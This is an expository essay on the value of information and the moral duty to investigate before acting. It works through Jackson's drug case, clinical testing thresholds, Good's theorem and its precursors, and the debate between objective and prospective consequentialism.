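# The value of information and the duty to investigate before acting

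## Deciding whether to find out more before acting

The value of information is how much better a person can expect a decision to turn out if she learns something before making it. Economists, statisticians and doctors use it to judge whether a survey, an experiment or a blood test is worth its price. Moral philosophers also ask whether someone who acts without investigating does wrong or is merely unwise, and whether investigating can itself wrong somebody.

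### The drug case

Jill is a doctor treating a patient called John for a rash that is mild but still worth treating. She can prescribe any one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the rash without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The philosopher Frank Jackson published this version of the story in 1991, but Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, traces its structure to Donald Regan's work of 1980.

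The natural answer is drug A, although Mason (2013) reports in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* that some philosophers favor whichever drug would in fact cure him. The case is interesting because A is the one drug Jill knows is not the best. If she chose whichever drug was most likely to be best, she would pick B or C, and John would have an even chance of dying from treatment for a rash.

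Drug A is the better choice because it has the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and an act's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. The probabilities here are Jill's credences, which are her degrees of belief, expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. Her credence that B is the cure is 0.5, and so is her credence that C is. Suppose, for illustration, that a cure has utility 100, relief 80 and death −1000, and that A is certain to bring relief. Then A has an expected utility of 80, while B and C each have an expected utility of (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −1000) = −450.

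Other writers use different numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses 100 for the cure, 90 for relief and −100 for death, which gives A an expected utility of 90 and the gamble 0. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, whose version Smith discusses, uses 50, 40 and −100, which gives the safe drug 40 and the gamble −25. The choice of numbers makes little difference. With a cure at 100 and relief at 80, A has the higher expected utility as long as death is below 60, as it surely is, since a utility of 60 would make death nearly as good as a milder rash.

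### What a test is worth

In Jackson's story, Jill has no way to find out whether B or C would cure John. Jackson wrote in the same article that when we act, we must use "what is available to us at the time" (quoted in full in Heydari Fard 2018, *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*). But sometimes a test is available. Suppose a laboratory can test John's blood and report which of the two would cure him.

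If the test is never wrong, Jill runs it, prescribes the cure and gets 100. Without it she prescribes A and gets 80. The test is therefore worth 20, and she should run it if it costs less than that. The value of information is this difference between the expected utility of deciding after learning something and the expected utility of deciding now, leaving out the cost of learning it.

Real tests make mistakes, so the definition has to allow for them. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, considers what Jill would learn in each way the world might be, which drug she would then prescribe, and how good the result would be. The paper then averages the results, using her credences before the test. If the test points to the right drug 99% of the time and Jill follows it, she cures John in 99 cases out of 100 and kills him in one. The average is 99 − 10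 = 89, so the test is worth 89 − 80 = 9.

If the test is 95% accurate, prescribing the drug it points to gives an average of 95 − 50 = 45, well below the 80 that drug A offers. Jill would therefore prescribe A whatever the result. The test is worth nothing because it would not change what she does, even though it would move her credence from 0.5 to 0.95. For the test to be worth anything, its accuracy *p* must exceed the value at which 100*p* − 1000(1 − *p*) = 80, which is 1080/1100, or about 98.2%.

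| Accuracy of the test | Expected utility of following it | What Jill does | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | follows the test | 20 |
| 99% | 89 | follows the test | 9 |
| 98.2% | about 80 | either | about 0 |
| 95% | 45 | prescribes A regardless | 0 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | −450 | prescribes A regardless | 0 |

The utility assigned to death doesn't affect the value of a perfect test, which is always the difference in utility between cure and relief, but it determines how accurate an imperfect test has to be to have any value. With the other utilities unchanged, a test would begin to matter at 90% accuracy if death were set at −100, but only at about 99.998% if it were set at −1,000,000. Many doctors would refuse to run a 1% risk of killing a patient for the sake of a full cure over partial relief, and they would be right to suspect the figure of −1000, because it makes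 the loss from relief to death only 54 times as large as the gain from relief to cure.

The table also covers only tests that answer B or C with one fixed accuracy. Many tests return a reading on a scale, where some readings are clearer than others. Imagine a test that is right 95% of the time overall. Half its results are sharp and right 99.9% of the time, while the other half are blurred and right 90.1% of the time. Jill can follow the sharp results and choose A after the blurred ones. Following a sharp result gives her 98.9 on average instead of 80, and she gets one half the time, so this test is worth about 9.5, whereas the plain 95% test was worth nothing. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that the usual models of medical testing leave out this kind of gradation, so following them leads to too little testing.

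The value of information has to be weighed against everything lost by finding out: money, effort, other people's attention, and the harm that delay does. If the laboratory fee and the wait together amount to a loss of 12, Jill should run the perfect test but not the 99% one. Tests can also hurt people directly. A perfect test that killed more than about 1.8% of patients would do John more harm than good in expectation, since at that rate its expected value falls to about 80 (100 − 1100 × 0.018).

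### The same reasoning in the clinic

Doctors have used this arithmetic for decades, usually to decide whether to treat a patient for a disease they may or may not have. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out two probabilities of disease to guide the decision. Below the lower one, the "testing threshold", the doctor should withhold treatment without testing. Above the upper one, the "test-treatment threshold", she should treat without testing. She should test and act on the result only if the probability is between the two.

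The two thresholds come from splitting the single threshold that applies when no test is available. In that case, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds *H*/(*H* + *B*), where *H* is the harm of treating someone healthy and *B* is the benefit of treating someone ill. A test is useful if its result could move the probability across that threshold. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, give the example of an exercise test after which the probability of disease is 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. A doctor who would treat at 0.76 would treat after either result, so the test would not affect the decision.

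Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, put real figures into the scheme, drawing on studies of 5,220 patients in Burkina Faso. Counting deaths alone, they found all three answers in one country:

- A feverish child under five in the rainy season had a 63% chance of malaria, far above the upper threshold of 3.2%. The nurse should treat at once, because even a negative result would leave too high a chance of a deadly disease.
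- An older patient in the dry season had a 1.7% chance, just under the lower threshold of 1.8%, and needed neither test nor treatment.
- An older patient in the rainy season had a 25% chance, between thresholds of 3% and 60.9%. This was the patient to test.

The third answer changed when they included costs. They calculated the highest price at which testing could still be the best option for anyone in the group. For older patients in the rainy season, on the standard drug treatment, that price was €0.64, and the test cost €0.71. The difference is only seven cents and depends on their valuing an averted death at €3,150, but it shows how a test can be informative and still cost more than it is worth. They also mention earlier studies in which health workers kept prescribing malaria drugs after a negative result, which made the test worthless however accurate it was.

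Deciding how much weight to give each outcome is harder than settling on the formula. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of when doctors start treatment for tuberculosis. Expected utility calculations put the threshold for treating one common form at around a 2–3% probability of disease, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. This may be partly because the physicians counted a death from needless treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. An expected utility calculation can include that preference but can't establish whether it is mistaken.

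### Acting, testing, asking and waiting

A person who is unsure what her act will do has four broad options. She can act now on the evidence she has, produce new evidence by looking or testing, ask someone, or wait.

Acting now is not always reckless. When Jill prescribes A at once, she takes full account of her ignorance, because she picks the drug that is good enough whatever the truth about B and C.

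The value of asking someone, like that of running a test, depends on how reliable the answer is. But part of the burden falls on the person asked, who may not give the reasons for the answer. Smith describes a doctor, Harry, who hears from a senior colleague that leaving his patient untreated is not the best option in expectation. Harry does not learn the probabilities behind this, so he still cannot choose between the two remaining treatments. People can also say how much the outcomes are worth to them, which no blood test can show. If John says that the itch remaining after drug A would hardly bother him, relief might deserve a 99 instead of an 80, and even a perfect test would then be worth only 1.

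Waiting is worthwhile when news will arrive by itself. Suppose a trial at another hospital will show within a month which of B and C is the cure, and a month of untreated rash is 5 points worse for John. Waiting then has a value of 95, compared with 80 for taking drug A today. If no news is coming, waiting only delays treatment. Some versions of the story rule out waiting, as Zimmerman's does, because giving John no drug makes him permanently incurable. De Rooij and colleagues think "wait and see" can be appropriate when a test is harmful or costly and the patient's probability of disease barely exceeds the lower threshold.

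### Where people disagree

Hardly anyone disputes the calculations above, but people disagree about what they leave out, including whether free information can ever be bad. It can lead to a worse outcome. Pettigrew imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to him. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so he plans to stay in. Then he learns that it is not raining, which raises the average for going out to 10. He goes out, but it is windy, so he gets 6 instead of the 8 he would have got by staying in. Such bad luck is compatible with Good's theorem, which proves that under stated conditions free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. The open question is what happens to people or groups who do not meet those conditions.

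A second dispute is over whether finding out is a moral duty or mere prudence. If the rash were Jill's own, skipping a cheap and perfect test would be foolish. Because the rash is John's, she arguably wrongs him by not testing, even if drug A then works. It is less clear whether failing to test is a wrong in itself or only a sign that she chose badly among her options. Some moralists also reject putting a number on how bad it would be to kill John. For them, the 1% risk that comes with the 99% accurate test cannot be weighed against the benefit of a cure, so they need to explain which risks, if any, a doctor may take.

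It also matters whether an act can be undone. If Jill gives John drug A today, she may still be able to give him the cure next year, but if she gives him the wrong one of B and C, he will die. One view is that a correct calculation already covers this, provided it includes the choices that each act leaves open. Others want a separate principle of caution for irreversible acts.

Someone may also have to bear the risk of finding out more. Suppose there is no blood test, and the only way to discover which drug cures is to give one of them to a patient, after which everyone with the complaint can have the right one. The first patient's expected value is −450 instead of 80, a loss of 530. Each later patient gains 20. The total gains exceed the loss once 27 others are waiting, but most people would still be appalled by the experiment. They disagree about what exactly is wrong with it and how far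 the objection extends to milder experiments, including those whose subjects do not know they are taking part.

The last question is whether we can trust a machine to judge when to find out more. An agent calculates the value of information from its own credences, so an overconfident agent will undervalue tests. Suppose an AI system in Jill's place has the same evidence but a misplaced credence of 0.999 that B is the cure. It would calculate an expected utility of 98.9 for prescribing B and a value of 1.1 for a perfect test. If testing reduced utility by 2, the system would skip the test and prescribe B, leaving John with an even chance of dying.

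## The expected-value case for looking first

Jill uses her current credences to work out what a test is worth. If those credences already fit her evidence, it is not obvious why she should want more evidence. The philosopher A. J. Ayer raised this puzzle in 1957, and the statistician I. J. Good answered it ten years later with a short proof. The proof supports the view that gathering evidence is an act like any other, which a person should choose when its expected benefits outweigh its downsides.

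### Ayer's puzzle

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells Ayer's example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only the news that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that news and many other facts about the race. Ayer was attacking the theory that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On that theory, both figures are correct, each for its own evidence. Anyone would rather bet using the figure based on more facts, but the theory gives no reason to prefer it.

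The puzzle remains if we treat probabilities as credences. Jill's credence that drug B is the cure is 0.5, which is what her evidence supports. If she runs the 99% accurate test, her credence will move to either 0.99 or 0.01. She thinks these are equally likely, so her expected credence after the test is still 0.5.

Earlier writers had mostly offered maxims. John Locke held that a man who judges without informing himself as fully as he can "cannot acquit himself of judging amiss". *The principle of total evidence reprised*, by Taroni, Aitken and colleagues, quotes this line by way of the economist John Maynard Keynes, who found the matter "highly perplexing". In 1947 Rudolf Carnap laid down a principle of total evidence, under which anyone who assigns a probability should use all the evidence available. Ayer asked why. Good answered that people use probabilities to choose what to do, and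 that someone who learns more first can expect to choose better.

### Good's proof

Good's theorem concerns a person who can make an observation at no cost before she chooses. Her expected utility is at least as high if she observes first as if she chooses now. The example of the 99% accurate test illustrates the proof.

Jill first works out the credences she would have after each result. To find her new credence in a claim, she conditionalizes, dividing her old credence in the claim and the result together by her old credence in the result. Before the test, her credence that B is the cure and that the test will point to it is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and her credence that the test will point to B is 0.5. If it does, her credence that B is the cure should become 0.495/0.5 = 0.99. She can then work out the expected utility of each drug after each result.

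| | Test points to B (probability 0.5) | Test points to C (probability 0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Drug B | 89 | −989 | −450 |
| Drug C | −989 | 89 | −450 |
| Best drug for each result | 89 | 89 | 89 |

For each drug, the average in the last column equals its expected utility before the test. This always happens, because the test adds no new possibilities. It sorts the possibilities Jill already had into two groups, and averaging within the groups and then across them gives the same answer as averaging over all the possibilities at once.

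If Jill chooses now, she has to pick one row and gets that row's average. If she waits for the result, she can take the highest number in each column. No row exceeds these numbers in any column, so their average can't be lower than any row's average. Here their average is 89, compared with 80 for the best single row.

The argument works for any number of acts and results. Write EU(*a*) for the expected utility of act *a* now, P(*e*) for the probability of result *e*, and EU(*a* | *e*) for the expected utility of *a* after that result. Then:

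EU(*a*) = Σₑ P(*e*) EU(*a* | *e*)

Σₑ P(*e*) maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(*e*) EU(*a* | *e*) = maxₐ EU(*a*)

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare looking before acting to setting tax policy state by state. Suppose the US government wants to maximize total income after tax and has to pick one tax regime for the whole country. It would do at least as well if it could give each state the regime that is best for that state. The possible results of an observation are like the states, and looking first allows a separate choice for each.

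The gain is zero if the same act would be best, or tied for best, whatever the result. That is why the 95% test was worth nothing to Jill. The gain is above zero if at least one result she considers possible would make another act better than the one she would have chosen without looking.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms shows the gain on a graph (in *The Value of Knowledge*). Suppose Jill plots the expected utility of her best drug against her credence that B is the cure. From about 1.8% to 98.2%, the best drug is A and the graph is flat at 80. Beyond those points it climbs steeply to 100 at either end. A test moves her credence from 50% to one of two points, and the expected utility of testing is the height, at 50%, of a straight line joining the graph at those points. The 99% test joins two points at 89, a gain of 9. The 95% test joins two points on the flat part, so it gains nothing. *Adding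 Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) explains that information is never worth less than zero because the graph of the best available act is always convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never passes below it.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof is valid, so a doubt about the theorem has to be a doubt about one of its assumptions.

- Looking is free. Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs along with money, so the theorem does not require anybody to have every accountant in town check a tax return.
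- Looking leaves the facts and the options as they were. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks if he is sure it is dry, he answers that he lit it a little while ago to make sure.
- Her aims stay the same, so that the utilities she uses after looking are those she used before. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends the inquiry to people who refine their values as well as their beliefs.
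- The act she chooses does not alter how probable the various states of the world are.
- She maximizes expected utility, and she is certain that she will conditionalize on the result and then choose the act that is best by her new credences. A compulsive loser who believes the evidence and then picks the worst act gains nothing by looking.
- What she learns is true, and exactly one of the possible results will come up.

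Free information may do harm when these assumptions fail, but Jill meets all of them. She does not need to trust the test either. Ahmed and Salow give the example of a punter who gets a free tip on a horse called Red Rum and has some opinion of how reliable the tipster is. If he thinks the tipster is useless, he ignores the tip and loses nothing. If he thinks Red Rum wins 70% of the time when the tipster predicts it will lose, he can bet a dollar on Red Rum at even money after that prediction and expect to make 40 cents.

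The evidence also doesn't have to make anything certain. Jill might glance at a smudged printout and be only fairly confident of what it showed, or she might just think the case over. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds if she now trusts her future credences. For example, her current credence in a claim, given that she will later have a credence of 0.7 in it, should be 0.7.

Ayer asked about evidence that a person already has, while the proof is about evidence she could get. Good replied that consulting one's own records is also an observation, so the theorem covers it as long as it takes almost no effort or money. Taroni and colleagues apply this to a murder trial in Venice. By their account, the court considered only a DNA match between the victim and a necklace from the defendant's flat. One laboratory had found no DNA profile before a second found the match, and nobody could rule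 out contamination. Investigators had also found a fingermark in the victim's blood that was neither the victim's nor the defendant's, and shoe marks that did not fit the defendant's shoes. These results were already available, so considering them would have taken almost no effort or money. A court that conditionalizes properly can't expect to decide better by leaving such evidence out, though this doesn't prove that the verdict was wrong.

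The statistician Dennis Lindley went further in 1985 and argued that cost should be the only ground for excluding evidence from a trial. He admitted that he might have overlooked something. Perhaps it was the assumption about conditionalizing, since courts have often withheld a defendant's past for fear that jurors would give it too much weight.

### From Hosiasson to Good

Several people had found the argument before Good. Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, published a version in 1931 in "Why do We Prefer Probabilities Relative to Many Data?". Torsell illustrates the argument with a bag of colored coins. Red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%. Forty percent of the coins are red, so a coin drawn at random lands heads half the time. Suppose a gambler wins 1 for calling a flip correctly and loses 1 for getting it wrong. If she can't see the color, she expects to break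 even. If she can, she calls heads on red coins and tails on blue ones, and expects to win (0.4 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.48 per flip.

Hosiasson's argument deals with repeated bets of this kind, while Good's covers any decision. But Pettigrew thinks the important step was to define the value of evidence by the choices it leads to, and he credits Hosiasson with publishing that definition first. Her result also shows that an observation that always reveals at least as much as another is worth at least as much. The Gestapo murdered her in Vilnius in 1942, and philosophers mostly neglected her paper.

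Frank Ramsey, who died in January 1930, had written a similar proof in two manuscript pages that Skyrms found in 1986. Ramsey concluded in the note, published as "Weight or the Value of Knowledge" (1990), that learning whether something is true brings a positive gain unless it is irrelevant. This is stronger than Good's theorem, and Jill's worthless 95% test seems to contradict it. But Ramsey's agent chooses from a continuous range, as a doctor does when she sets a dose, so a slight change in her credence slightly changes the best dose. Jill has only three drugs, and her credence must move a long way before she should switch.

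The statistician David Blackwell extended the result in 1951 in work that economists still cite. Leonard Savage proved it again in 1954, and his "sure-thing principle" helps explain why it is true. Savage imagined a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrat would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy it without knowing who will win. Similarly, whichever result Jill gets, she will think the act she then chooses is at least as good as the one she would have chosen without looking, so she should be at least as willing to look as not. Good knew of some of this work, and suggested that the main value of his own note was to connect Carnap's principle with maximizing expected utility, which "seventeen distinguished philosophers of science" had failed to do when they discussed Ayer's paper.

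### Paying for evidence and knowing when to stop

Most evidence takes time, money or effort to gather. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first published in 1991) describes medical expert systems that followed the same rule as Jill and recommended only tests worth more than they cost. One such system, Pathfinder, helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases.

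The cost of information may be easier to justify if one result can guide several decisions. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* shows that a further decision raises the value of information. Suppose John has an identical twin with the same complaint, and John's blood test would point to the right drug for both. The 99% test is worth 9 for each brother, so at a cost of 12 it would be too expensive for John alone but worth buying for the two of them.

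The rule is harder to apply when more than one test is available. Suppose Jill can order 95% accurate tests at a cost of 5 each. The tests are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. One test is worth 0, so if she looks only one step ahead, she will order none and prescribe A.

Two tests agree on the right drug 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), agree on the wrong one 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and disagree the other 9.5%. If Jill follows them when they agree and prescribes A when they disagree, her expected utility is (0.9025 × 100) + (0.0025 × −1000) + (0.095 × 80) = 95.35, which is 15.35 more than if she prescribes A without testing. The two tests together cost 10, so her net gain is 5.35.

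Jill should therefore stop only when no affordable series of further tests would be worth its total cost. If the first two results disagree, they cancel out and her credence returns to 0.5. She can't recover the 10 she has spent, so another pair of tests is as worthwhile as the first pair was. If the results agree, her credence in the drug they favour is about 0.997, and prescribing it has an expected utility of about 97. Even a perfect test could then add only about 3, so no test that costs 5 is worth having. Taroni and colleagues describe the value of perfect information as the most anyone should pay for evidence, so Jill can stop without working out the value of any particular test.

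Checking every sequence of tests is usually impossible, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of tests. Heckerman and colleagues propose a shortcut for cases in which no single test is worth its cost. The program ranks the tests by value minus cost, then checks whether the top two together are worth their combined cost, then the top three, and so on. It could still miss a good combination further down the list. It is uncertain how much is lost in practice by looking only one test ahead, but Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which doing so did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease.

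Because the first test is worthless on its own, it also matters how a limited budget is divided. If the laboratory can run only two 95% tests today and Jill has two patients like John, giving each patient one test is worth nothing, while giving one patient both tests is worth 15.35. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, found the same pattern in picking the best of many similar alternatives, where it is often better to ignore some alternatives completely than to measure them all equally.

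Small amounts of information can still have value, however, depending on the form they come in, as Whitmeyer (2024) argues in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. By a standard measure, the expected fall in entropy, a test that is right 56% of the time carries about as much information as a 1% chance of learning the truth for certain. The 56% test is worth nothing to Jill, but the 1% chance is worth 0.2, because one time in a hundred it would turn an 80 into a 100. Whitmeyer proves that even a very small amount of information has some value if the decision-maker gets it in the most useful form.

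### Beginning, continuing and ceasing

Pettigrew applies the same reasoning to inquiry in general, arguing that people should begin, continue, reopen or drop an inquiry when that option has the highest expected utility. In his view, nothing else determines whether such choices are rational. This is a bold claim, but it is only about rationality, so a doctor who cared nothing for her patient could satisfy the rule by skipping a test he badly needed.

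A detective who opens a murder case can choose only whether to take the first step, because too much may interrupt the full two-week investigation. The value of that step depends on how likely she is to take the later ones. Pettigrew compares this to a course of dental work in which some of the procedures make things worse for a while. The value of Jill's first test likewise depends on whether the second gets done. If only the first gets done, she has spent 5 and gained nothing. If the second also gets done, it adds 15.35 for another 5, a net gain of 10.35. She should order the first only if she thinks there is at least a 48% chance that the laboratory will run the second (5/10.35).

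Pettigrew thinks it is often reasonable to check something twice, for more than one reason, though this can seem pointless to anyone who thinks an inquiry ends once she knows the answer. A woman who has tugged at her locked front door may go back and tug again. The second tug will almost certainly give the same result, so it can barely change her credence, but it may still be worthwhile if a burglary would be very bad and the door is a few steps away. A traveler who packed a bottle of hot sauce three days ago may look in his bag again because his memory has faded. He was 99% sure when he packed it and is only 90% sure now, and looking would restore his confidence.

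It can also be right to abandon an inquiry that was worth starting. The inquiry may start to take more time or money, the decision may become less important, or a cheaper method may turn up. Pettigrew's detective searches through 24 hours of security footage because she believes DNA tests are expensive. When she learns that they are cheap, she should stop watching and order a test, however many hours she has already spent.

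These practical reasons to stop may apply long before a person stops being curious. The philosopher Graham Oddie proved in 1997 that, under similar conditions, a person never expects evidence to make her credences less accurate. The 95% test that was useless for treating John would still give Jill a better idea of which drug cures him. Someone who cared only about accuracy would nearly always have a reason to keep investigating. Pettigrew allows accuracy to count for its own sake, but a person who values it that way has to decide how much practical benefit she would give up for it.

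Pettigrew adapts an example from Jane Friedman in which two plausible rules about inquiry conflict. A glazier is counting the windows of the Chrysler Building so that she can bid for a lucrative contract. She overhears that Madison Avenue runs from north-east to south-west, and she already knows that Park Avenue is parallel to it. If she stopped to work out which way Park Avenue runs, she would lose count. A rule that people should always draw the conclusions their evidence supports would require her to stop, which seems wrong. But a rule that people should always do what their current inquiry requires would have her keep counting even if she overheard a stranger describing a numb face and blurred vision, when she ought to stop and work out what was the matter with him. Comparing the expected utility of counting with that of thinking gives the right answer in both cases.

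## Objective and prospective consequentialism on checking first

Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes. Objective consequentialists hold that the right act is the one whose outcome would in fact be best, while prospective consequentialists hold that it is the one with the highest expected value given the agent's evidence. Gathering information is a good case for comparing the two views, because it would be of no use to someone who already knew all the facts.

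Suppose B is the cure, but Jill can't tell this without a test. The laboratory offers a perfect test, but the delay reduces the value of John's outcome by 5.

| What Jill does | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, then gives the cure | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Gives A now | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Gives B now | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| Gives C now | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

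On the prospective view Jill should test, but on the objective view she should give B now, so testing and giving A are both wrong. Even before testing, Jill can work out that it is objectively wrong, because giving the cure now would be 5 better than testing first, whichever drug it is. The same goes for any inquiry that has some downside, as long as the agent could have done the best thing without it.

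Mason describes a driver who comes to a junction in the middle of the night. If she gets home quickly, she can send an email that may save many people a lot of money. Other cars are rare, but a crash at her speed would probably kill someone. If no car is in fact coming, stopping to look only wastes time, so the objective view implies that she should speed through.

Objectivists can partly avoid this problem by adopting actualism. Littlejohn, in *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty*, distinguishes actualists, who compare an act with what the agent would do instead, from possibilists, who also consider what she could do. If Jill didn't test, she would prescribe A and John would get 80, so an objectivist who is also an actualist can say that she ought to test. But by the same comparison she also ought to give B now, and she can't do both.

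### The objectivist's case

The usual defense is that a standard of rightness is different from a method of deciding. "Buy the shares that will rise most" correctly states an investor's aim but is useless as advice. Similarly, "give the drug that will cure him" can be the correct standard for Jill even though she can't follow it yet. The philosopher Fred Feldman, whose work Mason discusses, holds that a doctor in this position ought to give whichever drug would in fact be best. He has since added a separate account of what people should do when they don't know which option is best.

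On this view, calling the test wrong is not a criticism of Jill. Peter Graham gives the example of a man who leaves a party in another guest's jacket, believing it is his own. Graham thinks the man does something wrong but may be completely blameless. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, replies that the man has made a mistake but not necessarily a moral one. If he feels something unfamiliar in the pocket and drives home anyway, he plausibly acts wrongly, because he has ignored evidence that the jacket isn't his.

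Objectivists also have a simple account of why people investigate, which is that people want to discover what they already ought to do. If the test points to B, Jill would naturally say that B was the right drug all along. W. D. Ross made this point in 1930, although he later gave up the objective view. Graham revived the point in 2010 with a case about a promise. In Spelman's retelling, a woman called Phoebe has promised to turn on a light at 6 p.m. It is now 6, but all her evidence indicates that it isn't. You know the time, and when she asks what she is obliged to do, you tell her to turn on the light. You seem to be telling her the truth about a duty she already had.

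It is harder to explain why a good doctor would knowingly do wrong. Graham answers that wrongness comes in degrees. *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (Graham 2021) tentatively defends objectivism, on which a conscientious person will accept a minor wrong to avoid risking a much graver one. If we measure an act's wrongness by how far it falls short of the best available act, testing is wrong by 5, giving A by 20 and giving the lethal drug by 1100. Jill should be willing to do something that is certainly wrong by 5 when the alternative is an even chance of killing John.

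Littlejohn suggests another reply, that Jill's duty to play safe may be conditional on her ignorance. He imagines advising a student who would do best to go to law school but certainly won't apply. He can conscientiously tell her to choose a highly ranked philosophy program, the best of the options she will consider. Jill might advise herself the same way, since she knows she can't identify the cure.

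An objectivist can also treat a person's ignorance as one of the facts that determine what they ought to do. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, gives the example of a journalist who must double-check a story but would not have to if she knew for certain that it was true. Appealing to ignorance in this way is less help to an objective consequentialist, because if the story is true, checking it takes time and improves nothing, unless the checking has some value of its own.

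### The prospectivist's case

Jackson argued that the best outcome can't guide someone who doesn't know which act will produce it. He thought any ethical theory needs "a story from the inside of an agent". The prospective view seems to provide one, because Jill can work out from what she knows that she should test.

Zimmerman's argument, as Smith presents it, starts from the premise that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall. If no test is available, a conscientious Jill gives A, even though she knows that the objective view implies A is wrong. If she accepted that view, she would be deliberately doing wrong, so Zimmerman concludes that the view is false. The argument applies equally to the test, which Jill also knows is not the objectively best act.

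Smith finds two problems with it. First, Zimmerman allows a conscientious person to risk doing wrong. Suppose Jill thinks it 99.998% likely that the objective view is true, and hence that giving A is wrong. On Zimmerman's view she should still give A, and it is hard to see why falling 0.002% short of certainty should make such a difference.

The second problem involves Harry, the doctor who knows only that leaving his patient untreated is not the best option in expectation. If he does nothing, she might lose the use of her right foot. With one of the two treatments she might lose the use of her left hand, and with the other, her right hand. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would leave her untreated, even though he knows that this is wrong by the prospective standard. If Zimmerman's argument refutes the objective view, it refutes the prospective view too. Smith instead recognizes two kinds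 of duty, an objective one and a subjective one that depends on what the agent believes. Zimmerman rejects this solution because Jill wants to know what she ought to do, and two kinds of duty give her two answers.

Mason agrees that the prospective view doesn't always provide guidance and defends it on other grounds. She imagines a tennis player with three strategies. The first will win a lot of points but not the match. Of the other two, one will win the match and one will lose it badly, but the player doesn't know which. If only winning matters, the player should gamble. But most consequentialists don't think of morality like this, because they care how much good an act does, and a partly cured patient is much better off than a dead one. Mason compares these consequentialists to a company that wants its investment software to make as much money as possible. The company should tell the software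 to balance possible gains against possible losses, and would be foolish to have it pick whatever had the greatest chance of being the single best investment. Mason concludes that anyone who bases rightness on goodness should make rightness itself depend partly on risk.

This is a better argument than Zimmerman's because it doesn't depend on the claim that good people never knowingly do wrong. It also explains why Jill should test without supposing that testing could be the best possible act.

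### Which evidence counts

Harry's case led Zimmerman to revise his view that duty depends on the evidence a person has. He now says it depends only on the evidence she has used, or more exactly on the justified credences she has formed. Harry hasn't worked out the probabilities, so they don't affect what he ought to do.

A puzzle from Littlejohn shows what difference this makes. A doctor can give her patient a safe drug worth 40. There are two other drugs, a cure worth 80 and a lethal one worth −200. Her old statistics professor knows which is which, and will tell her if she can work out how likely it is that a defective widget in a factory came from Betaville. The factory gets 40% of its widgets from Alphatown, of which 3% are defective, and 60% from Betaville, of which 6% are defective. If she gets the answer wrong, he will still name a drug as the cure, but will flip a mental coin to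 decide whether to tell the truth. She says 75%, and he names one of the drugs.

Her answer is correct. Defective widgets from Betaville make up 3.6% of the total and those from Alphatown 1.2%, and 3.6/4.8 is 75%. Her evidence therefore guarantees that the drug he named is the cure, and giving it is worth 80. But suppose she is bad at math and only 60% sure of her answer. Then she should think there is an 80% chance he told the truth, so the drug he named has an expected utility of (0.8 × 80) + (0.2 × −200) = 24. The safe drug looks better unless she is at least 71% sure of her arithmetic.

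She ought to give the drug he named if duty depends on everything that follows from her evidence, but the safe one if it depends on the credences she has reasonably formed. Mason prefers a standard between these extremes, based on what a reasonable person would believe in the circumstances. This standard rules out crazy beliefs without requiring perfect reasoning, though it is somewhat vague about how much math a reasonable doctor can do.

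### Why look, if looking changes the duty?

A reviewer of Zimmerman's 2014 book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* points out an odd consequence of its view. In the reviewer's example, someone has to choose at once between two acts with the same possible benefit. One of them could be disastrous, so she decides that she must do the other. Then she gets another moment to think, realizes that the disaster is very unlikely and that the risky act is much more likely to bring the benefit, and changes her mind. Most people would say that she has corrected a mistake about what she ought to do, but Zimmerman has to say that she was right both times and that her duty changed while she was thinking.

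Jill's duty also changes when she tests John's blood. Her duty is first to test, and then, once she has the result, to give B. On Zimmerman's view, the result gives her this second duty rather than revealing one she already had. The reviewer asks why, in that case, a conscientious person would look for new evidence. If she only wanted to know her present duty, she could examine the beliefs she already has and discard the unjustified ones.

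As the reviewer admits, the prospective view can still require people to find out more, so it doesn't excuse laziness. The dispute is about what people are trying to achieve when they investigate. A prospectivist can answer that Jill tests because John is likely to do better if she does. The 15 points she expects to gain for him are enough reason to test, whether or not the result also tells her something about her duty.

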